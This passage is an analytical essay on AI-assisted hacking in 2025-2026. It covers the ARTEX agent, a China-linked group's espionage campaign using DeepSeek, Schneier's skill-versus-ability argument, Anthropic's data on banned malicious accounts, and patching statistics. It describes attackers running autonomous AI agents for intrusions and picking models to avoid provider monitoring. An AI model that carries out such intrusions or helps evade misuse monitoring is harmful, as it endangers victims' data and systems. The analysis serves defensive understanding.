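
After the bank attacks, ARTEX's developer stopped releasing public versions, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese developer makes Artex AI agent closed-source after South Korean bank hack* (2026). The developer could not recall copies that people had already downloaded. On 17 October, about a week later, CrowdStrike saw new attacks from a server running ARTEX.

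CrowdStrike attributes these attacks to Vapor Panda, its name for a hacking group linked to China. Its *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) reports that the group used DeepSeek and another commercial model. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) reports that the group targeted more than 200 organisations and used this one server to attack organisations in at least 14 countries in 11 days. CrowdStrike found extensive intrusions at two Latin American foreign ministries, a probable one at a third, and another at an interior ministry in the Middle East.

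CrowdStrike recovered records of the agents' work from the server, so its evidence of AI's role is again fairly direct. The evidence of damage is weaker than in the South Korean case, because Bot Mutiny found no confirmation from a victim or a government in CrowdStrike's report or the news coverage of it. CrowdStrike also sells protection against such attacks.

The 2025 campaign required people who could build a program to direct the agents. A year later, a comparable program was free to download, so neither the bank attacker nor Vapor Panda had to do the step Klein had called the hardest.

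The choice of model also changed. In 2025 Tiffany Saade, a researcher at Cisco, found it odd that a Chinese state group would use Claude, since an American company could watch what the group did. Saade suggested the group wanted to be noticed. Vapor Panda's use of DeepSeek is closer to what Saade expected of spies who want to stay hidden, though Vapor Panda left its own server exposed.

### Skill and ability

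Bruce Schneier's July 2026 essay *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* distinguishes skill, which is knowing how to do something, from ability, which is being able to get it done. For most of history, a person needed the skill to have the ability. Computers separated the two, because a program can contain one person's skill and give the ability to everyone who runs it.

Schneier's account begins in 1998, when seven members of the hacker group L0pht told the US Senate that they could take down the internet in 30 minutes. That would have required real expertise. Other people, whom hackers mocked as "script kiddies", ran attack programs they did not understand. These programs greatly increased the number of possible attackers, but each program could do only what its author had planned. An AI agent can also respond when something unexpected happens, so its user can get further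 without understanding the problem.

Doctors know how to poison people and bridge engineers know where to put explosives, but few of them do it. In the same essay, Schneier attributes this restraint to the moral code they learn during the long training that gives them the skill. He is also concerned that someone who gets the ability from a machine skips both the training and the moral code.

A reader of the essay replied that training also works as a filter, because teachers tend to fail students who seem dangerous and many violent people lack the self-discipline for years of study. Either way, the protection disappears when training is unnecessary. But the comparison fits hacking less well than medicine, because nobody needs a licence to hack and ransomware gangs have long included skilled people without such scruples. AI may therefore add unscrupulous attackers to a field that already had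 many.

Schneier expects limits on AI models to help for a few months at best, because people will share open models without them. He also thinks these smaller models are already as good as the leading ones, especially when several work together. In Britain's tests, however, open-weight models were several months behind the leading ones. The bank attacks suggest that this gap does not matter when the target is poorly protected.

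The Washington Post called the bank attacker an amateur, and Meyers said that "any pedestrian, non-hacker" could now use such tools. The attacker left session records open to anyone, but this does not prove inexperience, because Vapor Panda, which CrowdStrike considers a professional espionage group, made a similar mistake. The attacker also had to ask Claude where criminals sell stolen Korean data, which is stronger evidence of inexperience. Still, someone who could set up ARTEX, connect it to a model and run servers for it probably knew more about computers than most people.

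### What the misuse data can test

One attacker, who may have been an amateur, is not enough to show a trend. Guru and colleagues studied a larger sample of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the user's intentions and skill, how much the model could help, and the actual or possible damage.

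If Schneier is right, a user's skill should have little effect on how dangerous AI makes them. The data fit this fairly well. The correlation between technical skill and the rest of the score was 0.28, so skill accounted for about 8 percent of the variation. The number of different attack techniques a person used was an equally weak predictor.

A weak correlation can also come from poor measurement. Claude graded each user's skill from their prompts and use of tools. If half of the variation in those grades were error, the correlation with true skill would be about 0.40, and skill would account for 16 percent of the variation. The accounts are also not a random sample of attackers. Anthropic selected them from the accounts it had caught, choosing those with enough detail to analyse, so the sample leaves out attackers who relied on DeepSeek.

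The share of accounts with medium or higher risk rose from 33 percent in the first six months to 56 percent in the second. More of the users with low or moderate skill were using Claude inside networks they had already entered. Anthropic accepts that better detection may explain part of the rise. It also concludes that more people are using AI for attacks, but a higher share of risky accounts in a chosen sample cannot show that.

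Most of the banned Claude users wanted help preparing attacks. About 67 percent used Claude to develop malicious software, while only 6.5 percent used it for *lateral movement*, or moving from one machine in a network to another. The lateral movement group had an average risk score of 56, compared with 47 for all banned users. The amateur Schneier describes, who runs a complete attack, was therefore still uncommon among banned users in early 2026, though ARTEX came into use only later.

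The scores estimate risk, and for many accounts the damage was only potential. The data support the claim that unskilled people get substantial help from AI, but they do not show how many of those people succeeded. They also cannot be used to test Schneier's argument about norms, because nobody asked the users about their norms.

### Speed, incidents and losses

If AI has made attacks more harmful overall, the change should eventually appear in statistics that cover many attacks. Several series point upwards, but each has other possible causes:

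| Series | Change | Why AI might be responsible | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from a flaw's discovery to a confirmed exploit | 9.7 months in 2022, 10 hours in 2026 | Models can write exploits quickly | Recent figures may leave out slow exploits |
| Intrusions at financial firms | Up 43% in two years | AI lets one attacker try more targets | More customers to observe, better detection |
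| Cybercrime losses that Americans report to the FBI | Nearly $21 billion in 2025, after growth of about 27% a year since 2022 | AI makes deception cheaper | More fraud of other kinds, more reporting |
| Patches from software makers | Record rates by September 2026 | AI finds flaws faster | More software, more effort by human researchers |

The fall in exploitation time is the most dramatic change and the easiest to misread. Suppose that every year attackers exploit half of all new flaws within 10 hours and the other half after a year. A count at the end of 2026 will include the fast half of that year's flaws and almost none of the slow half, so the average for 2026 will be about 10 hours, compared with about six months for 2022. This effect may explain some of the reported fall. The rest fits what tests show about AI's ability to build exploits, but a quick exploit does harm only if somebody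 uses it on a system that still has the flaw.

The count of intrusions comes from CrowdStrike (2026) and covers "hands-on-keyboard" attacks, in which a person works inside the victim's network. It rose 43 percent in two years, or about 20 percent a year. The count is a poor measure of AI's effect because it leaves out attacks by agents working alone. If agents replaced human intruders, it could fall while attacks increased. CrowdStrike published the count in May, before the attacks on South Korean banks, and linked the rise to attackers' use of trusted accounts and online business software.

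The FBI's total includes many frauds in which nobody breaks into a computer, and the figure for 2026 will not appear until 2027. Losses from ransomware alone would be more relevant, but victims who pay often do not disclose it. The cost of lost work can also exceed the ransom, so a fall in payments would not prove that the damage had fallen.

The marked rise in AI attacks that the NCSC reported in November is the closest thing to a direct count, and it is good evidence that criminals were adopting the technology. But it does not show that attacks became more common overall. If 1,000 attacks happened every month and the share using AI rose from 10 to 60 percent, AI attacks would increase sixfold while the total stayed the same. Security experts told the Washington Post that probably no hacker now works without AI, in which case a count of AI attacks will soon be much the same as a count of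 all attacks.

A better test would compare how fast attacks have risen on different kinds of victim. AI should make the biggest difference to targets that used to cost too much to attack, such as small firms with unusual software. If attacks on them rose much faster than attacks on large banks, cheaper hacking labour would be a likely cause. If attacks rose equally on all targets, better reporting could explain the rise just as well.

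Cases from 2025 and 2026 show that attackers have used AI in harmful attacks, but the totals do not yet show how much harm it has added. The South Korean attacks exposed about 100,000 records, but large data thefts were not new there, since the card company Lotte Card had suffered a massive breach in 2025. Meyers found it significant that one person could attack so many organisations so quickly.

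### Who benefits first from repairs

The record number of patches is also good news, since each one fixes a flaw that an attacker might have found. AI has helped find many of these flaws, including the 271 that Mozilla fixed in Firefox. A programmer who commented on Schneier's essay said they had spent six months using AI to check one code base, and thought it would now be much harder to attack. Anthropic used Claude to analyse the data from the 2025 campaign, and a monitoring system built on language models detected the Hugging Face intrusion.

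South Korea's banks are trying to catch up in the same way, and have started hiring specialists and using AI tools to test their own systems. The head of the country's Financial Services Commission told parliament there was "no choice but to use AI" against AI attacks. The government is considering loosening its network separation rules, which keep banks' internal systems apart from outside networks. This would let banks use outside AI services to find flaws sooner, but would also weaken a barrier against attackers.

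Clive Robinson, another commenter on the essay, pointed out that software makers have an advantage over their customers because they can look for flaws out of attackers' sight and spread the cost over all their users. Customers usually have to respond after a flaw is public, in a hurry and at their own expense.

That public stage is where careful and careless organisations part ways. Suppose a software maker issues r patches a day, attackers need t days to turn a patch into an exploit, and an organisation takes d days to install it. If d is greater than t, the average number of flaws that attackers can exploit there at any time is:

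E = r × (d − t)

If d is smaller than t, the organisation installs each patch in time and the number is zero. With invented figures for a bank that installs patches in 3 days and a hospital that takes 90:

| | Bank (3 days) | Hospital (90 days) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 patches a month, exploit after 60 days | 0 | 2 |
| 2 patches a month, exploit after 1 day | 0.1 | 6 |
| 6 patches a month, exploit after 1 day | 0.4 | 18 |

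AI changes both numbers that the organisations cannot control. Attackers write exploits faster, and software makers publish more patches, each of which can reveal to attackers the flaw it repairs. The bank is slightly less safe during the two days before it installs a patch, but the extra patches remove four more flaws a month that attackers might have found themselves. The hospital gets the same repairs three months later, and in the meantime attackers can exploit nine times as many known flaws there as before.

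Software makers still have reason to look for flaws. If attackers can find the extra four with their own AI, leaving them unfixed would expose both the bank and the hospital for much longer. But the hospital benefits from a repair only after installing it, so defenders' use of AI may at first widen the difference between the two.

The growing number of amateurs adds to this difference. An anonymous reader objected to Schneier that a huge increase in unskilled attackers doesn't matter, because a defence that stops one of them will stop them all. This is roughly right for the bank, if all the attackers run the same free tool and the tool cannot get in. It doesn't apply to the hospital, where the tool does work. The hospital might have gone unnoticed for years if there were few attackers, but with many, somebody will probably try the tool on it before the 90 days are over.

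A large budget does not guarantee that an organisation is on the safer side of this divide. Shinhan and KB Kookmin, two of South Korea's biggest banks, both lost customer data. But regulators found basic deficiencies relatively often at electronic payment and online investment firms, which suggests that these firms need the most help. Installing patches automatically would reduce the hospital's 90 days more cheaply than hiring a security team. If old equipment makes that impossible, the hospital can disconnect the vulnerable program from the internet until a technician has fixed it.
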